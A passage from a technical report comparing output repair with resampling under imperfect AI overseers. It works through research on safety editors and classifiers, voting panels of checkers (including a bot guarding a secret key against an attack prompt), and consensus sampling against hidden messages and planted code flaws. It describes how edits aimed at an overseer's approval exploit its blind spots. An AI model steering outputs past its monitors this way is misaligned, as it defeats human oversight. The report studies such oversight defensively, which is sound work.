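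This method does not preserve the whole original answer. Each correction covers only one sentence, but the generator writes everything after it from scratch, so one early correction can change the rest of the answer. The training data also encourages more than minimal editing. Lou and colleagues had language models write the corrections under a prompt to rewrite bad sentences, keep good ones and improve neutral ones, so even acceptable sentences could change.

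A two-billion-parameter corrector improved the harmlessness of Llama2-70B-Chat's answers by up to 36.0%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum helpfulness gain of 41.2%, but its results section gives 76.1%, so the size of that gain is unclear. An eight-billion-parameter corrector raised the mathematical accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5%. GPT-4 judged the answers and had also written some of the training corrections, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

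As more sentences were corrected, harmlessness kept rising, but after a certain point helpfulness fell because the answers became too wordy. An overseer that looked only at harm would have missed the decline in helpfulness.

### Checking again and giving up

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, unlike RARR and Aligner, withholds a text when the repair fails. Its overseer, called the assessor, compares each answer with a list of written policies on subjects such as violence and privacy.

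The assessor turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, or vector, $z$, scaled to length 1. It represents each policy $p$ as a small set of directions in the same space, $U_p$, and computes

$$e_p = \lVert U_p^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

The score $e_p$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the vector lies along that policy's directions. Training raises the score for answers that violate the policy. The final verdict, safe or unsafe, depends only on a summary of the scores, such as the highest score and the average.

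If the verdict is unsafe, a second model, the rewriter, receives the question, the answer and the text of the highest-scoring policies, and writes a new answer. The assessor then scores the new answer. If it is still unsafe, the rewriter revises the latest version using the policies that the assessor still marks as relevant. If the answer is still unsafe after a fixed number of attempts, the system sends a standard refusal.

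The assessor can also locate a fault by hiding one stretch of text at a time and measuring how far a policy's score drops, but the rewriter doesn't receive this information. For the methotrexate letter, its input would show that the letter breaks a policy on dosing, but not that the problem is the word "day".

The rewriter is supposed to keep compliant and helpful content where possible, but its training doesn't reward this. In the first stage, the rewriter produced several versions of each unsafe answer, and Bei and colleagues trained it on the one the assessor was most confident was safe. In the second, they trained it to prefer versions the assessor scored as safe over those it scored as unsafe. A bland answer that drops most of the original can therefore beat a careful edit.

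After one rewrite, the assessor accepted 99.1% of the answers it had flagged, and within three rewrites it accepted at least 99.9%. The same assessor had selected the training examples, so these figures mainly show that the rewriter had learned to produce answers the assessor accepts. Refinement loops of this kind can inflate scores. Bei and colleagues also had two other models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, rate single rewrites on scales from 1 to 4. Rewrites counted as good if they scored at least 3 on every scale that applied.

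| Rewriter | Safety | Information preserved | Helpfulness | Good rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no special training | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PolicyMem | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

The outside judges gave the trained rewriter's answers an average safety score of 3.98 out of 4, so at most about 1% of the ratings can have been below 3. Nearly all of the 23% of rewrites that fell short must therefore have lost legitimate information or failed to help with the harmless part of the request. The scale for preserved information was also generous, because a rewrite automatically earned full marks if the original answer had nothing legitimate in it. This system was weakest at keeping the good parts of the original answer, which is the main reason for choosing repair.

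### Replacing only the suspicious words

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, put more effort into locating the fault. Their system, LLaDA-Guard, uses a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To judge a text, LLaDA-Guard estimates how well it fits each of two labels:

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

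A positive score means the text fits the label "unsafe" better than the label "safe". To find the words that raise the score, the system hides one word, or part of a word, at a time and computes the score again. If the score drops sharply, the hidden text was contributing a lot to it. The system then blanks out the words that contributed most and fills the gaps with words that fit the label "safe". Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, checks the result, and the process repeats until the classifier accepts the text or the system reaches its limit on replacements. The rest of the text stays unchanged.

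Lek and colleagues tested this on user prompts, not model outputs, so the results are evidence only about the mechanism. The classifier accepted an average of 37.6% of the rewritten prompts with the smallest of five budgets and 60.7% with the largest. The rate varied from 99% on one dataset to 17% on another. Hiding words one at a time worked better than a method that needs less compute, based on which words the model attends to when it classifies a prompt, which reached 53.0% with the largest budget. The choice of words therefore made a measurable difference, even with the same model filling the gaps.

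The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the new prompt still matches what the user wanted. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" becomes a request for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe". The edit is small and the result is harmless, but it's not what the user asked about. A clinic that repaired a letter this way could end up with advice that is harmless but about the wrong drug.

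### Editing images instead of blocking them

Image generators usually come with filters that block unsafe prompts or pictures. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model to edit unsafe pictures instead. SafeEditor receives the prompt and the picture, describes what is wrong, and produces a new picture. It repeats this on its own result until it finds nothing more to change.

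To compare it with filters, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each system rejected pictures that were in fact safe.

| Method | Safe pictures rejected, across three sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| LatentGuard (checks prompts) | 16.8–29.3% |
| GuardT2I (checks prompts) | 0.8–1.2% |
| LLaVAGuard (checks pictures) | 10.5–16.9% |
| ImageGuard (checks pictures) | 30.9–37.7% |
| SafeEditor | 0–0.4% |

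These rates don't measure the same thing. A filter rejects a picture at the first alarm, but SafeEditor was counted as rejecting a picture only if it still failed after three rounds of editing. If SafeEditor wrongly flagged a safe picture, changed it and then accepted it, the table wouldn't count this as an error. The comparison still reflects a real difference, because a user loses the whole picture when a filter raises a false alarm but gets only an unnecessary edit under repair. The rates don't measure how much SafeEditor's unnecessary edits change. GPT-4o supplied the safety labels for this test and had also decided which pictures needed changes in SafeEditor's training data.

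A second test compared SafeEditor with methods that change the prompt before generating the picture. Without any protection, 85.3% of the pictures were safe. SafeEditor raised this to 94.4%, and its pictures matched the prompts almost as well as the unprotected ones (32.6 against 33.6 on an automatic measure called the CLIP score). PromptGuard made 96.9% of the pictures safe, but its CLIP score fell to 25.1. SAFREE, another prompt-based method, came close to SafeEditor on both measures, so editing finished pictures had a clear advantage only over PromptGuard.

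In SafeEditor's training examples, the safe pictures were newly generated rather than strictly edited from the unsafe ones. GPT-4o looked at each unsafe picture and made small changes to its prompt, and an image generator made a new picture from the revised prompt. In one case, a picture that humiliated a person was replaced by one of a person holding a sign with a positive message. Although the prompt changed little, nothing forced the new picture to keep the same person, pose or background. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because existing image editors need concrete instructions, which are hard to write for every unsafe picture. They also found that pictures scored higher on an automatic measure of attractiveness after more rounds of editing. They count this as a benefit, but it shows that the edits went further than safety required.

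### Steering before there is anything to repair

Some systems avoid the problem by influencing the output as the model writes it. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about pictures. A question about how to run faster is harmless if the picture shows a park, but not if it shows the edge of a cliff. In the paper's method, SafeCoDe, a judge model first decides from the question and picture whether the situation is safe. During roughly the first five steps of the answer, SafeCoDe then raises or lowers the probability of words that typically begin a refusal. It also compares the model's predictions for the real picture with those for a blurred, noisy copy, and favours words that depend on what the picture shows.

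Liu and colleagues compared SafeCoDe with several other methods, including Self-Examination, in which a model judges whether its own output is harmful.

| Model and method | Correct decisions in safe and unsafe situations | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B with Self-Examination | 49.7% | 19.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B with SafeCoDe | 74.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with Self-Examination | 53.1% | 11.0% |
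| Qwen3-VL-32B with SafeCoDe | 65.0% | 6.3% |

The SafeCoDe results in the table used GPT-4o as the judge. When Qwen3-VL-32B acted as its own judge, it still decided correctly in 63.0% of cases and refused 7.7% of harmless requests, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a stronger model.

These results favour steering over a check at the end, but they don't show whether steering would beat a rewrite, because Self-Examination checks an output without rewriting it. Steering and rewriting also suit different faults. SafeCoDe influences whether a model refuses, so it could stop a dangerous answer from starting, but it couldn't change one wrong word in the middle of a good letter. It also needs access to the generator's word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. An operator without that access can still repair the finished text.

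Among the methods that do edit, only RARR and LLaDA-Guard put a number on how much may change.

| Method | Who edits | What the design preserves | What gets checked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | A large language model with worked examples | Everything beyond a limited number of characters | The edited passage against the next piece of evidence, with no final check |
| Aligner | A small trained model | No fixed part, though training begins with copying | Nothing |
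| Stream Aligner | A small trained model, after each sentence | The sentences already corrected | Nothing |
| Self-Refine | The generator | No fixed part | The whole answer, by the generator |
| PolicyMem | A trained rewriter | No fixed part, though the task is to keep compliant content | The whole answer, by the assessor that flagged it |
| LLaDA-Guard | The guard model | Every word outside the budget | The whole prompt, by a separate classifier |
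| SafeEditor | A trained image model | No fixed part, though its training prompts changed only slightly | The whole picture, by SafeEditor |

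## The case for resampling, and the condition that decides between the two

Resampling needs only the generator and the overseer, not an editor. The safety case for preferring it to repair is again reconstructed, mostly from research on sampling from language models under constraints.

Resampling produces a new draft without keeping any of the old text. In the methotrexate letter, an editor has to find the daily alarm as well as the wrong dose, whereas a generator that starts again with a weekly dose will probably write a weekly alarm to match. Resampling also avoids anchoring on the old draft. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models solved more problems by starting afresh than after seeing their own failed programs.

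Resampling also doesn't search for the edge of what the overseer accepts. A program that looks for the smallest passing edit stops as soon as the verdict changes, so if the overseer draws its boundary in the wrong place, the edited output can easily pass while still being unacceptable. For example, changing "15" to "2" satisfies a limit on the weekly total but wrongly prescribes 2 mg every day. A newly generated letter isn't written to meet that limit, and it would presumably seldom prescribe that dose every day.

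*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a general version of this argument. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe. A search for the apple that scores best on an imperfect test can pick the rotten one however many good apples there are. But the argument only works if most of the heap is good, and for some prompts most of what a generator writes is bad.

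### What resampling preserves

Let $G(y)$ be the probability that the generator produces output $y$ for a given prompt, $A$ the set of outputs that the overseer accepts, and $G(A)$ the probability that a draw is accepted. A system that resamples until the overseer accepts will release $y$ with probability

$$G(y \mid A) = \frac{G(y)}{G(A)} \quad \text{if } y \text{ is in } A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

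Conditioning on acceptance restricts the generator's own distribution to accepted outputs. All accepted outputs become more likely by the same factor, so one that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. No other method preserves all of these ratios, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out.

This matters for safety because resampling can't make any kind of fault more than $1/G(A)$ times as common as it was, where $G(A)$ is the share of the generator's outputs that the overseer accepts. Suppose the generator reveals another patient's name in one letter in 10,000, and an overseer that checks only doses accepts half of the letters. At most two in 10,000 released letters will then contain such a name. Repair has no comparable limit, because an editor can introduce faults that the generator would almost never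 produce, as RARR did when it changed NBC to MeTV.

The limit is weak when the overseer rejects nearly every draft. If it accepts one in a thousand, a fault it doesn't check for could become up to a thousand times as common.

### Two senses of the smallest change

Repair is supposed to change as little as possible, but so does resampling, if "change" refers to the distribution of outputs. A standard measure of how far a distribution $Q$ is from the generator's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

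$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, G) = \sum_y Q(y) \log_2 \frac{Q(y)}{G(y)}.$$

For an accepted output, $G(y)$ equals $G(A)$ times $G(y \mid A)$. Substituting this shows that for any method that releases only accepted outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, G) = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, G(\cdot \mid A)\big) - \log_2 G(A).$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if $Q$ is the conditional distribution. Resampling draws from that distribution, so it gives the smallest possible divergence, $-\log_2 G(A)$, which is one bit if the overseer accepts half of the drafts and about ten bits if it accepts one in a thousand. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) treats this conditional distribution as the ideal for any system that must always satisfy a constraint, and proves that in general no practical language model can be trained to match it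 exactly, so some filtering of finished outputs is still needed.

Repair is minimal with respect to the individual draft. If $d(x,y)$ is the edit cost of turning draft $x$ into $y$, ideal repair applies the nearest-point map

$$T(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} d(x,y),$$

which leaves accepted drafts alone and moves each rejected one to the closest accepted output. No other rule has a lower edit cost for any draft, so none has a lower cost on average. *Learning Probability Measures with respect to Optimal Transport Metrics* (2012) proves the matching result for distributions. Among all distributions confined to a set, the nearest-point map produces the one that takes the least work to reach from the original, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance.

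*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a generator that writes five-bit strings, all 32 of them equally likely. The rule accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Resampling gives each of them a probability of 1/17.

Özgü and colleagues use the example to criticise *token masking*, a common way to make a language model follow a format. Masking blocks any symbol that would make a valid output impossible. It permits both 0 and 1 as the first bit, so the generator writes 0 half the time. It then has to write four more zeros, so 00000 comes out with probability 1/2.

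In the same example, nearest-edit repair can fix any of the 15 invalid strings by flipping the first bit, since they all start with 0 and have a 1 somewhere later. Four of them, such as 00100, contain only a single 1, so flipping that bit to get 00000 would also work. If the repair program breaks these ties by flipping the first bit, it outputs 00000 only when the generator produced it, which happens with probability 1/32.

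| Method | Probability of 00000 | KL divergence from the generator | Average number of bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1/17 | 0.91 bits | 1.38 |
| Nearest-edit repair | 1/32 | 0.94 bits | 0.47 |
| Token masking | 1/2 | 2.00 bits | No finished draft to compare |

The averages in the last column include the 17 strings that need no change. Resampling changes about three times as many bits as repair and distorts the distribution only slightly less. Breaking the ties the other way would raise the probability of 00000 to 5/32 without affecting the average number of bits changed, so even a program that always finds the smallest edit can make some outputs more likely for no good reason.

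Repair probably distorts real text much more, because a language model is more likely to write some texts than others. It might almost never write a letter with a weekly dose and a daily alarm, but a one-word repair produces that letter every time the draft wrongly gives a daily dose and includes a matching alarm.

### The price of a faithful sample

The average number of draws, $1/G(A)$, can be large. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 samples followed the required format.

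Masking avoids the waste, but the distortion in the five-bit example also occurs with real models. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measures it as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. When Qwen3-8B wrote balanced brackets, the distance between the masked and conditional distributions was 0.996, where the maximum is 1. For small sets of valid JSON, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. A format check wouldn't reveal the distortion, because every masked output follows the format.

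Some methods reduce the waste with less distortion or none. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) record each beginning that can't lead to a valid output and exclude it from later draws, which still gives exactly the conditional distribution. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to correct the masked probabilities. Their method takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking and cuts the average KL divergence by a factor of four to five. Both methods need a rule, such as a required format, that can be applied to an unfinished text. An overseer that judges a whole letter usually doesn't provide one.

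### Checkers that vote

Resampling leaves every accepted output unchanged, good or bad, so it depends on the overseer to catch the bad ones. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) uses a panel of language models as the overseer. The generator writes a reply, and $n$ checkers separately reason about it and vote. If at least $k$ of them disapprove, the system discards the reply and the generator writes a new one. This repeats until a reply passes.

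Watts and Sokol's test case is a customer-service bot that is given a secret key and told never to reveal it. To predict how often a bad reply would get through, they collected 50 replies to one attack prompt, 11 of which revealed the key, and had each reply checked 50 times. Checkers approved good replies 95.3% of the time and bad ones 18.4% of the time.

Their simpler estimate assumes that every bad reply has the same 18.4% chance of fooling a checker and that the checkers' votes are independent. The failure rate then falls exponentially as the panel grows, dropping tenfold each time the operator adds 3.5 times the cost of an unchecked reply. A more cautious estimate gives each of the 50 replies its own approval rate, because some bad replies are more convincing than others. The same tenfold drop then requires adding 13.4 times the cost of an unchecked reply.

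Watts and Sokol extend both curves to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at about 41 and 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. A sample of 50 is too small to support that extrapolation. Even if one reply in a hundred revealed the key in a way that fooled every checker, the sample would have a 60% chance of containing no such reply.

They then ran the system with six checkers, rejecting a reply if four disapproved, until it had approved 1,000 replies. Of these, 32 revealed the key. This failure rate of 3.2% lies between the predictions of 2.2% and 4.2%, but only because two errors partly cancelled out. The system rejected 137 replies, all but one of them correctly, so the generator had written 168 bad replies out of 1,137, or 15%, compared with 22% in the calibration sample. The panel missed 19% of the bad replies, while the simpler estimate implies a miss rate of only 8%. If the generator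 had written bad replies as often as in the calibration sample, the same panel would have had a failure rate of about 5%.

More votes help only if most checkers see the fault. If a bad reply has a 70% chance of fooling each checker, a majority vote becomes more likely to approve it as the panel grows. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found many such cases among answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using a majority of nine votes instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

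Judges from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which should have happened less than once if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent judges would have reached about 94%. The task is unrelated to safety, but the result makes it hard to assume that several copies of one model vote independently.

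An operator could also have a panel vote on repaired replies. Voting can improve oversight, which helps both repair and resampling.

### When a repaired output is less likely to be bad

Resampling and repair both release some bad outputs, so the safer method is the one that releases a smaller share. The condition below is original to this report, although its formula for resampling has the same form as Watts and Sokol's failure rate.

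For a given prompt, let $p$ be the probability that the generator writes a bad output, $m$ the overseer's miss rate and $a$ its false alarm rate. A draw is bad and accepted with probability $pm$, and good and accepted with probability $(1-p)(1-a)$. The system discards all other draws. The probability that a released output is bad is therefore

$$r = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

If released repairs are bad with probability $q$, repair is safer exactly when $q < r$.

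The value of $r$ depends heavily on the generator. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones. If 10% of the generator's outputs are bad, only 1.2% of released outputs are bad. If 90% are bad, 48.6% of released outputs are bad, because the overseer receives so few good ones.

Real overseers can be much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, reports error rates for a language model that checked MATH-500 answers and for AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers. The table shows the formula's results for these rates and for those of a single judge from Iyengar's panel.

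| Overseer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | $r$ at $p = 0.1$ | $r$ at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10% | 5% | 1.2% | 48.6% |
| Language model checking MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 78.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 22.8% |
| One judge from Iyengar's panel | 50.7% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 83.1% |

AceMath-7B-RM gives the safest results, although it rejects two in five correct answers. In resampling, a false alarm mostly means drawing another sample, while a miss lets a bad output through. However, its tests used artificially corrupted answers, and it might miss more of the mistakes models make naturally.

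The probability $q$ has a similar formula. Suppose a share $s$ of repairs is genuine and leaves the output acceptable as a whole, so that a repair that fixes the dose and damages something else counts as a failure. Let the overseer accept failed repairs at rate $m'$ and reject genuine ones at the usual false alarm rate $a$. If the system withholds any repair that the overseer rejects, then

$$q = \frac{(1-s)m'}{(1-s)m' + s(1-a)}.$$

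With $s = 0.8$, $q$ is 2.6% if the overseer misses 10% of failed repairs and 11.6% if it misses half of them. The miss rate for failed repairs has its own symbol, $m'$, because it may well exceed $m$. Editing, unlike resampling, is aimed at the overseer's approval.

Dividing bad releases by good ones for each method removes the false alarm rate from the comparison. Repair is safer when

$$\frac{1-s}{s}\, m' < \frac{p}{1-p}\, m.$$

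If the overseer is equally good at catching both kinds of failure, the condition reduces to $1-s < p$, which means the editor has to fail less often than the generator. An editor that succeeds 80% of the time is then the safer choice whenever the generator is bad more than 20% of the time. If the overseer misses half of failed repairs but only a tenth of bad drafts ($m' = 0.5$, $m = 0.1$), that threshold rises to 56%.

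*REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) derives a related condition for plans that a program can check step by step. Repair keeps the valid beginning of a failed plan and asks the model for a new ending. It solves more problems than a fresh attempt if its advantage on plans with a usable beginning outweighs its disadvantage on the rest. The condition is based on how often each method succeeds. It has no term for bad plans that pass, because Mazaheri's checker makes no mistakes.

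The inequality $q < r$ compares only released outputs, so it may be the wrong comparison if refusing is harmless. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and the system allows only one new draw or one repair, with $s = 0.8$ and $m' = 0.5$.

| Method | Releases a bad output | Releases a good output | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new draw | 9.0% | 9.5% | 81.5% |
| One repair | 10.0% | 76.0% | 14.0% |

Repair is far safer than resampling by the inequality, at 11.6% against 48.6%, but it releases slightly more bad outputs per request. A clinic that can easily phone the patient instead of sending a letter might prefer resampling, since its main concern is how many patients receive a dangerous letter. An operator whose system must produce some output, like the car approaching an obstacle, has more reason to use the inequality.

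### A rejection is evidence about the prompt

Each prompt has its own failure probability $p$. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also models the problem this way. The prompts that lead to rejections tend to have a high $p$, so an operator who knows that a generator's outputs are bad 10% of the time overall can't just put $p = 0.1$ into the formula.

Success rates differ greatly between prompts. *Bank-World* (2026) had AI agents attempt each of 25 banking tasks eight times. The model listed as Sol passed every attempt on eight tasks and none on five. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all eight attempts at a task would succeed or all would fail less than 1% of the time. Iyengar found a similar pattern for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which succeeded in an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally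 hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Suppose 90% of a clinic's prompts are easy, with $p = 0.1$, and 10% are hard, with $p = 0.9$. The overseer again misses 10% of bad drafts and rejects 5% of good ones, so it rejects 13.5% of drafts for easy prompts and 81.5% for hard ones. By Bayes' rule, one rejection raises the probability that a prompt is hard from 10% to 40%. If the system resamples until a draft passes, an operator using the average $p$ of 0.18 would expect 2.3% of the resampled letters to be bad, but 20.2% would be.

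If a prompt is hard to answer, the output may also be hard to repair. When the generator writes the wrong dose because it has never learned the right one, the same model will probably fail as an editor, so $s$ falls as $p$ rises. Repair avoids this problem when the editor has information that the generator lacked, such as the patient's record or a table of doses, whereas resampling gives the generator no new information.

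Repair has a different problem on easy prompts. At $p = 0.1$, a third of the rejected drafts are false alarms with no fault to remove, so an editor can only leave the letter as good as it was or make it worse. A fresh draw has a 90% chance of being good.

### Repeated draws and caps on attempts

Many overseers have blind spots that stay the same from one draw to the next. The clinic's original rule rejects "once a day" but always accepts "every morning". Suppose that for one prompt the generator writes "once a day" in 97% of drafts, "every morning" in 2% and the correct "once a week" in 1%. A single draw has a 2% chance of releasing the dangerous "every morning" letter. The chance rises to 17.5% with up to ten draws and to two in three with no limit, because the rule keeps rejecting the usual wording until one of the rarer ones appears.

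For a single prompt, a cap on the number of draws changes how often the system releases anything, as Iyengar's exact formula for repeated sampling shows. It doesn't change the share of released outputs that are bad, though across a mixture of prompts it changes that too. The table continues the example of the clinic where 10% of prompts are hard, after the overseer has rejected the first draft.

| New draws allowed | Releases nothing | Share of released letters that are bad |
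|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 18.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 20.2% |

Easy prompts mostly pass on the first new draw, so the later draws go to hard ones. If released repairs were bad 11.6% of the time, a single new draw would be safer than repair, but ten draws would be less safe than repair. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms the pattern for mathematics, where an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong.

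Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this with programming problems. Models wrote programs until one passed a limited set of tests, and a more thorough set then showed whether that program was correct. A correct program earned one point, an incorrect one that had passed the limited tests lost points, and giving up scored zero. With a four-point penalty for incorrect programs, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main experiment, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try at all. The share of incorrect programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

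A cap can also give a guarantee against faults that no overseer could see. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses secret messages in ordinary-looking pictures and deliberately planted flaws in code, which inspection may provably fail to detect. In each round, one of several models, chosen at random, produces an output, and the system compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. The system is unlikely to accept an output that only one or a few of the models would plausibly produce. After $R$ rounds without acceptance, it releases nothing.

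Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models, where the operator chooses $s$. If each of those models would produce a planted flaw once in a million outputs, $R = 50$ rounds keep the risk to at most one in 20,000, whatever the other models do. The operator doesn't have to know which models are safe or what the flaw looks like. The guarantee covers only outputs drawn from the models, so editing an output afterwards would void it. However, even harmless models often assign very different probabilities to the same text, and the system may then refuse most of the time.

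Repair loops need caps for the same reason resampling does: each new attempt is another chance to produce a flawed output that the overseer consistently misses. A rewriter that reads the overseer's objections may produce such an output sooner than random draws would, since each objection rules out a wording that the overseer can recognise as flawed.

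## Experiments that compare repairing with trying again

Repair is safer than resampling when $q < r$, which depends heavily on how often an editor fixes a bad output and how often the generator writes a good one. Researchers have measured these rates mostly for code and mathematics, where tests or a known answer show whether an output is correct. They usually count the problems each method solves and rarely measure how many bad outputs an unreliable overseer would let through, which matters more for a letter about methotrexate.

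Most of the experiments also put no limit on the size of a repair, so strictly speaking they test asking the model again with feedback. But models that see an old attempt tend to stay close to it, so the results still suggest what happens when a system keeps most of a rejected output.

### Giving both methods the same number of attempts

A system that repairs its failures gets more attempts than one that answers once, so it would probably solve more problems even if the old attempt were no help. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) allowed for this by comparing repair with fresh drafts and letting each method generate the same number of programs. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Python problems from two collections, HumanEval and the harder APPS. In the repair condition, when a program failed its tests, the model received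 the program and the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a new version. In the other condition, the same model wrote only fresh drafts.

The results depended on how the budget was split between drafts and repairs. On APPS, GPT-4's success rate with ten drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was only 0.97 times the rate for 22 fresh drafts. More drafts consistently helped, but more repairs of the same draft often didn't justify the extra computation. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close enough to a correct program for repair to work.

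They also found it hard to predict when repair would work better than trying again. Stronger models repaired more of their failures on easy problems, but fresh drafts succeeded more often on those problems too. This fits the earlier concern that outputs from hard prompts may also be hard to repair.

The models could often make the right change once they had better feedback on what was wrong. In a small test, GPT-4's repairs to its own programs succeeded 33.3% of the time when it explained the faults itself and 52.6% of the time when human programmers explained them. If an overseer catches failed repairs and bad drafts equally well, a 33.3% success rate makes repair the safer choice only when more than 67% of fresh drafts are bad. At 52.6%, that threshold falls to 47%. Explanations from a stronger model also helped Code Llama and GPT-3.5, and repair then beat fresh drafts at every budget.

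### Anchoring on a failed program

A model that repairs its own program gets the old code and usually some information about the failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* separates the effects of these two inputs. The experiment used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight code model, on the 378 short Python tasks of the MBPP+ benchmark. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight retries.

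In the resampling condition, the model was given only the task again. In the other three, it also saw its failed program. One of these added only a notice that the program was wrong. Another added the test output, which showed a failing input, the expected result and the actual result. The last added the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

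| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | Resampling | Old program and notice | Old program and test output | Old program, test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The smallest model failed 164 tasks on its first attempt. Resampling solved 69 of them, and each form of repair solved 46. With the largest model, the difference between resampling and the best form of repair was not statistically significant, though the repair used 2.5 times as many tokens. Someone who compared repair only with the first attempt would have concluded that the test output raised the smallest model's score by 12 points, but resampling scored 6 points higher than repair.

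The test output made no significant difference at any size compared with the bare notice. This is surprising, because the output included failing inputs from the same tests later used to score the repaired program, which should have given it an advantage.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* attributes the lower success rates of repair to *anchoring*, the tendency of a model shown its earlier attempt to produce nearly the same thing again. The experiment scored how much of the code in consecutive attempts matched, and counted a retry as nearly identical if the score was above 0.95 out of 1. Under resampling, 2–14% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 33–68% when the model saw its old program. A successful one-character fix would also score above 0.95, so the measure can't distinguish a precise repair from a wasted retry, but the lower success rates suggest that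 many of these retries were wasted.

To test whether long prompts alone confuse small models, the experiment also added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt. They had no significant effect, so the harm seems to come from the model's own failed program rather than extra text in general. Asking for a diagnosis first reduced the number of nearly identical retries by about a third, but for the smallest model it used 5.5 times as many tokens as resampling and still solved fewer tasks.

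Anchoring was about equally strong at all three sizes, but it reduced the larger models' accuracy less. The same pattern held for DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another company. Its smallest version solved only 20.1% of tasks at the first attempt, and it scored 13.8 points lower when shown its failed program and a notice than with resampling. The largest Qwen model solved 70.9% at first and scored 1.9 points lower. Across six versions of the two models, first-attempt accuracy closely predicted the size of the loss, with a correlation of 0.96. Six versions are too few to establish a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that a stronger model's failed attempt is usually closer to a correct program and therefore better to edit.

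### Less exploration in reasoning models

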